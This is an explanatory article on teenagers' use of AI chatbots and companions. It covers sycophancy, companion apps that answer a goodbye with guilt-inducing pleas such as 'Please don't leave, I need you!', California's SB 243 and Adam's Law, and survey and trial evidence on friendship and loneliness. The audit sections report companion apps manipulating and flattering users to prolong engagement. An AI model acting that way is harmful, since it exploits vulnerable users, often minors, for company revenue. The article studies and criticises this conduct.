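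Ha's argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Displacement requires the chatbot to replace the difficult conversation, but a teenager might equally use it to calm down before having one. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 adults discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI. Those with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (0.26 standard deviations). They also expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18). Both results give Ha's argument some support, but participants were asked about someone they would go to for advice, not the person they had fallen out with.

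Displacement could also start with the friend who is supposed to listen. Across four preregistered studies, Shastry and Gray (2026) found in *Go Cry to Gpt* that people who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting others to ChatGPT and spent less time doing it themselves. A girl might then avoid a difficult conversation with one friend because another friend has told her to ask a chatbot.

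Ha and colleagues say AI can help teenagers who are disabled, live in rural areas or have little access to counselling, and they do not want to keep teenagers away from it altogether. They add that a well-designed system could encourage users to reflect and send them back to other people. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study using data from their phones, which should show much more clearly whether the difficult conversations are disappearing.

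### A chatbot that speaks up for the absent friend

The obvious reply to Ha is that a chatbot does not have to flatter. It could ask the girl what her friend would say about the quarrel, or point out that an unanswered message is not always a snub. Cheng and colleagues' results give this some support, because people who talked to the disapproving chatbot were more willing to make amends than those who talked to the flattering one. But the study had no group that talked to no chatbot, so we can't tell whether the disapproving one made people more willing to make amends than they would have been otherwise.

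Other experiments have tested chatbots that argue back, mostly about politics and other opinions. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations with AI*, had 1,035 people talk with chatbots that opposed their most polarised political views, and those views became less extreme. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot before a discussion with another person. They trusted an opposing chatbot less than the other chatbots but changed their opinions more after talking to it. However, those who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views used more expressions of agreement with their human partner afterwards, so agreement from a chatbot evidently does not always make people more stubborn with each other.

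A quarrel is harder than a political argument because it involves hurt feelings. There is little evidence on personal conflicts. *AI's Rational Empathy Promotes Reconciliation in Conflict* tested role-play with a language model in two experiments and reports a favourable result in its title. *Conflict Solving Through Chatbot-Guided Reflection* describes a chatbot that leads users through six possible sources of a conflict. In a pilot with 12 people, participants became better at clarifying each side's view, but other effects were limited and the sample was too small to show much either way.

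A chatbot can acknowledge feelings without approving of what someone did because of them. For example, it can say "it hurts to be left out" without saying "you were right to post her messages". UCLA Anderson Review reports an experiment on workplace tension with more than 1,200 participants, in which people felt less angry after talking to a chatbot that expressed empathy than after talking to one that ignored their emotions. However, someone who feels less angry may still not apologize.

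The main difficulty is that the chatbot has only the girl's account of the quarrel. It can suggest that the friend was probably busy or embarrassed, but this is a guess and may be wrong. If the friend meant to hurt her, a chatbot that keeps making excuses for the friend could push the girl to apologise to someone who treats her badly. A question such as "What do you think she would say happened?" is safer, because the girl at least knows the friend. It also makes her consider the friend's perspective herself.

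Another solution is to let both people talk to the chatbot. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples used a chatbot together, and some said it could offer a third perspective in a dispute or help them take a step back. They also noticed that it encouraged them to acknowledge each other's feelings instead of arguing about who was right. But two fifteen-year-olds who are quarrelling are unlikely to sit down with a chatbot together, and by the time they are willing to, they have probably started to make up.

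## Companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving, and the rules against them

An AI companion can be harder for a teenager to close than a chatbot that has answered her question about a quarrel, because some companion apps reply to a goodbye much as a hurt friend would. One such reply reads, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

The message relies on the norm of reciprocity by presenting the app's attention as a gift and leaving as ingratitude. Between friends, the same complaint can be fair. If Mary gives up a Saturday for Amy, and Amy goes home after ten minutes because something better came up, Amy ought to feel bad, and her guilt might lead her to make it up to Mary. A companion app has no other plans to give up, and it can hold the same conversation with thousands of people at once. The user also cannot make it up to the app, because nothing she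 does leaves the software better off, and she may get the same message the next time she says goodbye. All she can give is her time and money, which go to the company.

### How the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to software. Users did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. The figure rose above half in the longest conversations. The people who talk most to a companion are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the app a chance to try to keep them there.

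The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, after which the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, or 1,200 in all. In the paper's abstract, they call these "real farewells", but the users were simulated.

Two of the researchers classified the replies, counting as manipulative any that used at least one of six tactics. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app for mental wellbeing, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and it falls to 31% if Flourish is included.

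The table gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies. The last two columns come from a later experiment, in which adults received one of these replies after saying goodbye.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Seconds adults stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 1.0 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.9 |
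| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.5 |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 | 3.6 |
| Restraining the user, in words | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 | 1.6 |
| Carrying on as if nobody had said goodbye | | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | | 16 | 0.2 |

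The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used several tactics. Open claims of hurt, the clearest appeal to guilt, appeared in about 8% of all replies from the five apps, less often than the headline figure might suggest.

De Freitas and colleagues say it is unknown whether replies that make users feel guilty for leaving come from developers' instructions or from the way companies train the models. Some may also come from the character's role. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and one written as a jealous boyfriend may well object when the user leaves. The companies do have a motive, since they earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Flourish produced no such replies, which suggests that other companies could prevent them too.

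### What kept adults talking

All the experiments used American adults. In the main one, 1,161 people with an average age of 42 chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

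Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the ordinary one did. De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times, but from a low baseline, because people who got an ordinary goodbye hardly wrote anything afterwards. When the companion claimed to need them, people stayed an extra 26 seconds on average. At one goodbye a day, that would add up to less than three hours a year. The experiment may understate the effect on a devoted user, however, because these participants had only just met Jessie. They also said goodbye because the software told them to, and a teenager who needs to sleep or meet a friend has more to lose by staying.

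Guilt did not explain why the participants stayed. They rated how guilty, curious, angry and entertained they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived. Curiosity partly explained why they stayed when Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger partly explained the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies, perhaps because people wanted to tell Jessie off. However, participants gave these ratings after the extra conversation, which may have affected their answers.

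De Freitas and colleagues doubted that guilt would matter much in a single brief conversation, since people usually feel guilty towards those they are close to. Another of their experiments, with 1,160 adults, compared conversations of five and 15 minutes and found no difference in how long people stayed. But the app in that experiment only hinted that it had something more to say, so the result cannot show whether appeals to guilt become more effective over months.

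People may keep replying more out of politeness than guilt. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote at least one more message. Participants answered courteously in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. Among participants told that the chatbot needed them, 54% were courteous. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough", another offered to talk again after eight that evening, and a third replied, less kindly, "you're going to stop existing lol".

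These people knew they were talking to an AI and owed it nothing, yet many said goodbye to it as they would to a person. That fits Nass and Moon's idea that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, but the support is weak because the sample left out everyone who closed the chat without replying, and there was no human partner for comparison.

In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges on an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 70 out of 100 after the claim of need, 46 after a neutral goodbye, and 43 after the hint about something more to say. The risk of losing customers may therefore discourage companies from using the neediest replies, but customers seem not to mind the hint, which was the tactic that held people longest.

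### Guilt among teenagers who know it is software

De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a subject for future research. The closest evidence about this age group comes from Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), who analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used keywords and a language model to find those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. A topic-modelling program grouped similar quotations, and two of the researchers then organised the groups into themes.

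Some of the posts describe the guilt that a needy companion seems designed to produce. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, while knowing that the chatbot was not real. Another reported that a character acted upset on hearing that the user would be away for a while. (Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase the posts to protect the writers, so these are not the teenagers' exact words.)

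The researchers use "perceived reciprocity" to mean the experience of a give-and-take relationship with a system that may feel nothing. They trace it to three sources.

The simplest is that the companion's replies fit what the user writes. If a boy writes that he failed a test and his father is furious, the reply mentions the test and the father. A character in a novel may also comfort him but can't respond to what he says.

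A companion and its user also have a shared past. A companion that asks a teenager on Thursday how Tuesday's test went appears to have been thinking about him in between. Users in the study worked to preserve this past by saving old conversations, correcting the software when it lost details, and copying characters' histories to new accounts.

The last source of guilt is the companion's apparent self. It has a stable name, a way of talking and preferences of its own, so it seems like somebody who can be hurt, and users feel they owe it something for its attention. People don't feel guilty for closing a search engine, even though it also gives relevant answers and may keep a record of past searches.

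Namvarpour and colleagues propose the scheme for analysing such relationships and did not test whether any of the three sources causes attachment. Researchers could test this by giving some users a companion with memory and others the same companion without it.

The posts cannot show how common this guilt is. The researchers counted 1,730 posts under the theme that includes it, but the theme also covers stigma, trouble at school and too much screen time. The search also favoured posts about problems, with extra points for those that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with recovery. The instructions for choosing quotations prioritised dependence and difficulty stopping. A teenager who chats with a character for fun and stops without difficulty would rarely appear in such a collection, if she posted about it at all.

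The writers' ages are also guesses, based on details in their posts such as mentions of teachers and exams. In a check of 1,000 posts, 95% of those the model labelled as relevant to teenagers were labelled correctly, but nobody verified how old the writers were.

Even one credible account can show that a user may feel guilty without believing that anyone is there, and this could happen for several reasons. Guilt may be a habit that a hurt tone triggers before the user thinks about who is speaking. Or the user may hold two ideas at once. Neugnot-Cerioli reports that many teenagers know that a chatbot is not a person and still feel that it is like someone. A third possibility is that the guilt is about the user's own conduct, as when a girl who has promised every night for months to come back feels that she is breaking her word, whoever heard the promise. The Reddit posts aren't enough to tell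 these explanations apart, but the differences matter for the choice of remedy, because a reminder that nobody is there addresses only one part of the second explanation and none of the third.

### California's two laws

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots. One of them, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is artificial. After every three hours of continuous use, it must also remind the minor to take a break and repeat that the companion is not human. It must also take measures against sexual content. The law has applied since 1 January 2026 and does not mention guilt or farewells.

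Earlier versions of California's SB 243 came closer to addressing apps that make users feel guilty for leaving, through two duties that are not in the final text. One version, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the July version, describes a duty to prevent strategies that manipulate users emotionally to maximise engagement.

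The second law, SB 1119, restores much of this for children. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it. The law covers everyone under 18 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The table compares the two laws on the cues that make a companion hard to leave.

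| Cue | SB 243, for known minors | Adam's Law, for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeming human | Disclosure, repeated every three hours | Repeated notices, and no claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Resisting a goodbye | Nothing | No discouraging breaks, and no suggesting that the child needs to return often |
| A shared past | Nothing | Memory of earlier conversations off by default |
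| A special bond | Nothing | No romantic interest, and no claims to understand the child through a unique relationship |
| Paying to keep the relationship | Nothing | No requests for gifts or purchases presented as necessary to maintain it |
| Long sessions | A break reminder every three hours | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default |

Only a parent can change the default settings. Users aged 16 and 17 may resume a stored conversation, as long as the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them.

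Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). This seems to leave a gap. The new law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors without setting a later date for the deletion, while the duties that replace them begin six months afterwards. During those six months, companies would apparently owe teenagers only the general disclosure and suicide-prevention measures that they owe everybody.

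The new law, Adam's Law, also covers more teenagers than SB 243, which protects a minor only if the company knows the user's age. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections to everyone. Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots too, because its definition depends on whether a system can meet social needs over repeated conversations, not on how the company markets it.

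*A Victory for Children*, from the California State Senate, says that companies will be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against emotionally manipulative outputs that foster reliance. "Please don't leave, I need you" is an easy case, since it discourages a break and implies an emotion. A hint that the app has one more thing to say is harder to classify. It doesn't tell the child to stay or claim any feeling, yet it kept adults in conversation more than twice as long as the plea did. Courts may have to decide whether arousing a child's curiosity as they try to leave counts as discouraging a break.

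Role-play raises another difficulty. If a teenager writes a story with a companion that plays a frightened soldier, the soldier will say he is afraid. It would be odd to treat this as a claim that the software has feelings, but the same story can also contain a message to the user about leaving.

The rule about money also has a limit. It can forbid sales pitches that appeal to the relationship, but the bill alone can put the same pressure on someone who is already attached. One Reddit user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable, and the company may not have needed to say anything about the relationship.

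There is no direct evidence yet that either law changes how teenagers feel or behave. The best indirect evidence favours the ban on discouraging breaks, because most adults in the experiment with Jessie wrote nothing more after an ordinary goodbye. California could provide better evidence from July 2027 if researchers compare how hard teenagers find it to stop before and after the change, both there and in a state without such a law.

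### Bans, drafts and design frameworks

Character.AI, the company behind one of the six apps in the audit, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, and did so late that November. A ban removes every cue for users the company identifies as minors, but they can still go to other services. Namvarpour and colleagues describe users who recreated a lost character on another service, although one said it would not feel like the same companion.

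Governments outside California have considered both regulating how companion apps treat users who want to leave and banning minors from using them. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services that would require companies to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use and forbid them from obstructing a user who wants to leave a companion. In the United States, senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would ban AI companions for minors across the industry, after Character.AI adopted a similar restriction on its own app, and would require chatbots to disclose regularly that they are not human. Both texts may have changed since then.

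Voluntary frameworks can be more specific about language. Neugnot-Cerioli brought together people from AI companies, child-safety organisations and universities for a two-day workshop. They agreed that systems should not discourage users under 18 from leaving or claim to be the only one who understands them, and should make it completely clear that they are not human.

One exercise at the workshop shows how chatbot replies with the same advice can direct a teenager either to other people or back to the chatbot. The teenager has fought with a best friend who gets jealous of other friends. Both replies suggest a calm talk and offer the same words to open it. The cooler reply ends by suggesting a trusted adult if the teenager feels stuck. The warmer one claims to have gone through the same thing "at your age" and ends by asking the teenager to report back on what the friend says so they can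 plan the next message together. Participants considered the warmer reply riskier, although its advice was sound.

The warmer reply doesn't appeal to guilt, but it makes guilt more likely later. The invented memory looks like a personal disclosure, which the teenager might answer with one of their own, and the request to report back creates a small obligation. After a month of such requests, not reporting back could feel like letting someone down.

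Workshop participants disagreed about how much empathy a chatbot should express, because warmth may encourage a teenager to seek help but may also increase dependence. Their framework is not binding, and Neugnot-Cerioli presents it as a prototype based on expert judgement, without proof of long-term effects. Adults also judged the two replies on teenagers' behalf. The adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment mostly preferred the warmer of two chatbots, so they might have chosen differently.

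Namvarpour and colleagues propose a framework that includes a principle they call ease of exit, which means that a companion should let conversations end naturally and never act jealous or abandoned when the user goes. To enforce this, they suggest a layer of software around the language model that checks each reply before the user sees it and could catch any that make the user feel guilty for leaving. They have not built or tested such a system for companions, and recommend comparing the same companion with and without it.

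### What a reminder can achieve

Of California's measures for minors already in force, only SB 243's reminder is meant to interrupt a long conversation. If a teenager feels guilty about leaving even though she knows the companion is software, reminding her that it is software gives her no new information.

A reminder could still help some users. A 13-year-old who has begun to wonder whether the companion is a person may need to hear that it is not. Others may know this but lose sight of it late at night, in the middle of an absorbing story. The reminder also interrupts the conversation, which can be useful whatever its wording, because it gives users a place to stop without having to say goodbye.

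SB 243 requires a reminder only after three hours of continuous conversation. A boy who talks to a companion for 40 minutes every night never reaches that threshold, though he spends 20 hours with it in a month. In the audit, companion apps produced manipulative farewells after only four exchanges. Adam's Law will end a session after an hour by default, without relying on persuading the user.

A reminder also has to compete with what the companion says. Suppose a banner tells a girl that she is talking to an AI and suggests a break, but when she types goodbye, the character begs her to stay. The banner repeats a fact she already knows, while the plea draws on how she treats other people. In the experiment on warning labels, a banner lowered adults' trust in a flattering chatbot but did not clearly reduce the chatbot's influence on their willingness to make amends. The experiment tested advice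 rather than guilt, but it gives little reason to expect more from a notice that tells users something they already accept.

The wording of a notice might matter. "You can leave at any time, and nothing happens to the character when you do" directly answers a girl's worry about what leaving does to the character, while "This is an AI" leaves her to work that out. The more direct message may not help a girl who feels bound by her own promises, and it could upset a lonely teenager who takes comfort in being missed. Nobody seems to have tried it with teenagers.

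A fair test would compare reminding users that the companion is an AI with the more obvious remedy of removing its plea for them to stay. Researchers should not assign teenagers to an app that makes them feel guilty, but they could work with one that already does. A third of its users would get an ordinary goodbye instead of the plea, a third would get both the plea and a reminder, and the rest would use the app unchanged. After a month, researchers could measure how guilty users feel when they leave and how long they stay after saying goodbye. If the reminder does no better than the unchanged app, a law that relies on disclosure is addressing a mistake that few teenagers make.

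### When the companion disappears

Strong protections have drawbacks for teenagers who already rely on a companion. One user in the Reddit study had used an app to manage mental health problems but lost access for being a minor. Another stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan, fearing that someone could identify or hack them. According to Eichen and Leong, California's attorney general has proposed age-check rules that require more than a user's own statement of age and allow facial analysis as one method. More teenagers may soon have to choose between a face scan and leaving a platform.

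Many of these users did not oppose limits. Some wanted platforms to block sexual material for younger users but keep the parts that gave them comfort or let them write stories. Others asked for time to adjust and for something to use instead.

Suddenly losing a companion can hurt users even when no rule is involved. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find a site unavailable. Another described a character as dead after an update changed its personality. In an earlier Drexel study of 318 posts about Character.AI, by some of the same researchers, some users described feeling sad and anxious when away from the chatbot, or trying to quit and returning days or weeks later. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* reports that the team wants designers to offer ways to leave "without a sense of abruptness or finality".

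Like the rest of the posts, these accounts over-represent users who had problems, so they cannot show how many teenagers a ban would harm or for how long. Some may feel relieved after a week. A user who has tried to quit several times might even welcome having the company decide for them, because they would no longer have to refuse a character's pleas to stay.

For a teenager who sees the companion as a friend, though, a ban is like being dropped without explanation. If a human friend stopped replying, she could ask what she did wrong, apologise or hear the other side from a classmate, but she can do none of this when a character is deleted. She may also lose months of conversations in which she worked out things she has told no one else.

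Companies could reduce the shock without using guilt by announcing the cutoff date well ahead, letting users download their conversations, shortening sessions in stages and naming a person or service to turn to. They would need to write the companion's last messages carefully, because a tearful farewell would be another appeal to guilt. No one has tested these steps with teenagers, but they cost little compared with building an age check.

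From 1 July 2027 under Adam's Law, a 14-year-old in California who has talked to the same companion for a year may find that it no longer brings up anything she has told it, unless a parent links an account and turns the memory back on. Turning off the memory removes one of the three sources of perceived reciprocity and may well make the companion easier to leave, but at first she may also feel as if a friend has forgotten her.

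## AI companions and friendships in surveys and longer trials

Surveys can show roughly how many teenagers have an AI companion. To find out whether those teenagers get on worse with their friends, researchers need to follow the same people over weeks or months, and most of the trials that do so have involved adults.

The widest recent survey comes from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which published it on 17 November 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, reports that it surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 between 28 May and 21 August, in 16 countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Poland and Brazil. The published averages combine 15-year-olds, who see their classmates every day, with 22-year-olds, who may have left education, so they describe young people as a whole better than they describe teenagers.

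### Friends and companions in 16 countries

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that about 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship and 33% had an AI companion. The second figure comes from a list of things respondents had used AI for, in which 82% had looked up information, 68% had asked for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 33% could therefore include people who had typed to a chatbot for company only once and didn't have a companion in the way that people have a friend.

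The two figures together imply that most companion users have a close friend they see in person. Only 7% of respondents lacked such a friend, while 33% used AI as a companion. Even if everyone in the 7% were a companion user, the remaining 26 percentage points, or about 79% of companion users (26 ÷ 33), would be people with a close in-person friend.

Those friendships could still be weaker than other people's. Век's *Исследование* (2026) reports that 41% of participants in the survey described their in-person friendship as highly supportive and close, compared with 26% for online-only friendships. Participants with better in-person friendships tended to be less lonely and to rate their own lives more highly, while the quality of online-only friendships made little difference.

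Opinions of AI companions varied a good deal by country. Gault reports that almost half of Australian companion users rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of Polish users. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common. Gallup's researchers warn that young people may expect different things from a chatbot and a friend, so the high ratings don't show that Australians get as much from one as from the other. A boy who expects only quick and kind replies from a chatbot can rate it highly for those alone.

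Companion users reported more loneliness than the others, and people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for companionship. The researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads to companion use, companion use changes people's social lives, or something else explains the link.

### Estimates from 12% to 72%

The usual baseline for American teenagers is a survey published in July 2025 by Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's online safety. The group's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) concludes that companion use is "mainstream teen behavior". The full report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), names platforms such as Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI, along with "similar conversational AI systems".

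The 72% in that survey had used a companion at least once. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily. About one in three teenagers had used companions for social interaction or relationships, including role-play and practising conversations as well as friendship, according to a summary by CHC, a children's mental-health organisation. This means that more than half of those who had tried a companion had not used it for anything social.

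In September and October 2025, the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 about chatbots in general. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that nearly a third used them every day. But only 16% said they used them for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Moore, Kelly and Dvir, two psychologists and a psychiatrist who work with adolescents, cite two different kinds of figure in *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (2026). One is the 72%, and the other comes from research in which 13% to 20% of teenagers had sought support from AI for emotional concerns during two months of 2025.

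Common Sense Media's newer surveys do not repeat the 2025 question, so they cannot show whether companion use has risen or fallen since then. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) presented results from 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It counts chatbots and companions together, and 77% of the teenagers had used AI in their free time. This figure is not comparable with the 72% from 2025 because it includes, for example, a teenager who asks ChatGPT for a film recommendation.

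Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), an earlier survey of 1,204 children of the same ages, asked "How often do you use AI for…?" about a list of purposes. Of the 86% who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about 32% of all the children surveyed.

| What counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion | Americans aged 13 to 17, 2025 | 72% |
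| Used a companion at least a few times a month | The same group | 52% |
| Used a companion for social interaction or relationships | The same group | About a third |
| Used a companion daily | The same group | 13% |
| Used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | Americans aged 13 to 17, 2025 (Pew) | 12% |
| Used AI as a companion | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 2026 | 33% |
| Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | Americans aged 9 to 17, 2026 | About 32% |

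Some of these survey questions are about using a particular kind of product, and others are about using AI for companionship. Each kind misses some teenagers whom the other would count. A boy who once had Character.AI play Napoleon so he could learn dates for a history test has used a companion product, but not for companionship. A girl who tells ChatGPT about her friends every night may answer no when a survey asks about companion apps, because she thinks of ChatGPT as a homework tool. Her case is more interesting than his for research on reciprocity.

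Surveys with broad wording can also count ordinary nerves as companionship. The JED Foundation, a mental-health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also turned to it for company or at difficult moments, such as when they felt stressed or lonely. NPR also interviewed a 15-year-old from Texas who was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He was stressed, but seeking reassurance about a grade is quite different from befriending a chatbot.

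The word "companion" poses the same problem in surveys of adults. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counts 27% of American internet users as "AI companion users" because they have used language models for social, emotional or personal purposes. Yet only 11% of those users surveyed would rather talk to the AI than to friends or family, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

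Most young people do not seem very attached to chatbots either. Only 11% of the teenage users in Common Sense Media's October survey said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and 4% of the young people chose ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without. But overall figures like these can hide a small group for whom a chatbot matters a great deal, and most of the worry is about that group.

### Three explanations for the same link

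In several surveys, AI use was associated with loneliness or distress. In Common Sense Media's spring survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The JED Foundation found that students who turned to AI when in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts.

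The first of these comparisons is weaker evidence about companions than it seems, because its definition of AI included search summaries, image editors and writing assistants. A child could be a daily user without ever talking to a chatbot. Daily use was also more common among teenagers (29%) than among 9- to 12-year-olds (17%). If teenagers are lonelier than younger children, age alone would produce part of the gap.

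In the same survey, 48% of AI users who had a harder time making friends had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who found it easy. There are three possible explanations for this difference.

Chatbots may displace friends by taking up time. Young people who had used AI on the day before the October survey had spent about an hour on it, and teenagers who spend an hour with a companion in the evening could otherwise spend it calling friends. Displacement can also happen when teenagers still sit with friends at lunch but no longer tell them anything important.

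Or the teenager may have gone to the chatbot because their friendships were already weak, which researchers call selection. Adolescents who preferred a chatbot that talked like a best friend had worse family and peer relationships, which fits this explanation well. Selection also fits the finding that 47% of AI users who struggled to make friends had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, compared with 37% of other AI users. A shy boy who rehearses how to join a conversation is trying to make friends, but he would show up in a survey as a lonely teenager who talks to AI.

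The remaining possibility is that something else causes both companion use and having few friends. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 out of 1,000 teenagers live in tense households, where 60% use a companion and 50% have few friends. In the other households, 20% use one and 10% have few friends. Even if companion use and friendship had no effect on each other, about 27% of companion users would have few friends, compared with 14% of non-users.

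| | Companion users | Of these, with few friends | Non-users | Of these, with few friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense households | 120 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Other households | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| All | 280 | 76 (27%) | 720 | 104 (14%) |

Companion users are almost twice as likely as non-users to have few friends, although the companions did not cause this difference. It disappears when researchers adjust for family background by comparing users and non-users from the same kind of household. However, researchers can only adjust for factors they have measured.

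The Gallup survey offers some candidates for such a factor. Young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it covered were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. Gault reports that this link remained substantial after the researchers accounted for age, gender, country, urban or rural residence and the relationship with parents. Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026) adds that family finances, safety at home and relationships with people close to them had the strongest links with how respondents rated their lives. A girl with no coach or teacher to confide in might well turn to a chatbot and also find it harder to make friends. But the survey linked the lack of a trusted adult to a lack of friendships, and this could explain the connection between friendships and companion use only if it were also linked to companion use.

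All three explanations could be true at once, even of the same teenager. For example, a boy with an unhappy home might start talking to an AI companion because he is lonely, find it easier than talking to his classmates, and end up lonelier.

### Following the same teenagers

Researchers can make some progress by surveying the same teenagers twice, for example in September and June. They then estimate two equations:

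June friendship = a × September friendship + b × September companion use

June companion use = c × September companion use + d × September friendship

Each equation also has a constant, which does not matter here. The numbers a and c measure how far people stay as they were. If b is negative, teenagers who used companions more in September had worse friendships in June than their September friendships would predict, as the displacement explanation implies. If d is negative, teenagers with weak friendships took up companions more, as selection implies. For example, if b is −0.2 for each daily hour and two girls both rated their friendships 6 out of 10 in September, the one who used a companion for two hours a day would be expected to rate hers 0.4 points lower in June than the one who never used one.

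A third factor can still mislead the researchers. A teenager who lives in a tense household all year may score lower on friendship in every survey. With three or more surveys, researchers can compare each teenager with their own average, which removes the influence of anything that stays constant, but not of things that change. If a boy's best friend moves away in August, he may be using a companion heavily by September, before his other friendships have begun to suffer. By June they have suffered, and the earlier companion use appears to be the cause.

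Researchers have found it easier to establish the order of events for distress than for friendship. For *AI Technology Panic* (2024), Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, with an average age of 13. They found a selection effect in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Using AI for escape and social contact mediated the link, while using it for entertainment or practical tasks did not. However, the surveys predate many of today's AI companions, and two surveys cannot separate changes within a teenager from stable differences between teenagers.

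Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that more recent, preliminary data suggest young people with worse mental health seek out AI for help and that using it may then make their problems worse. If so, the harm would fall mainly on those who most needed help. This harm is not yet established, and the outcome is again mental health.

There is less evidence about adolescents' friendships than about their moods, and mood doesn't reliably show how good a friendship is, since an anxious adolescent can still have an excellent friend. Thao Ha's 18-month study of teenage couples should help because it measures the relationships themselves.

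### Trials that assigned adults to chatbots

Random assignment addresses both selection and third factors. If researchers decide by coin toss who gets a chatbot, lonely people and people from tense homes will be spread about equally between the groups, as will people with troubles the researchers didn't ask about. Any later difference between the groups must come from the assignment or from chance. The long chatbot trials have all used adults, and they differed in what they assigned.

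Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks for their paper *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The nine groups differed in whether participants typed or spoke to ChatGPT, whether its voice was neutral or more expressive, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The researchers found no significant effect of the mode or topic of conversation on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

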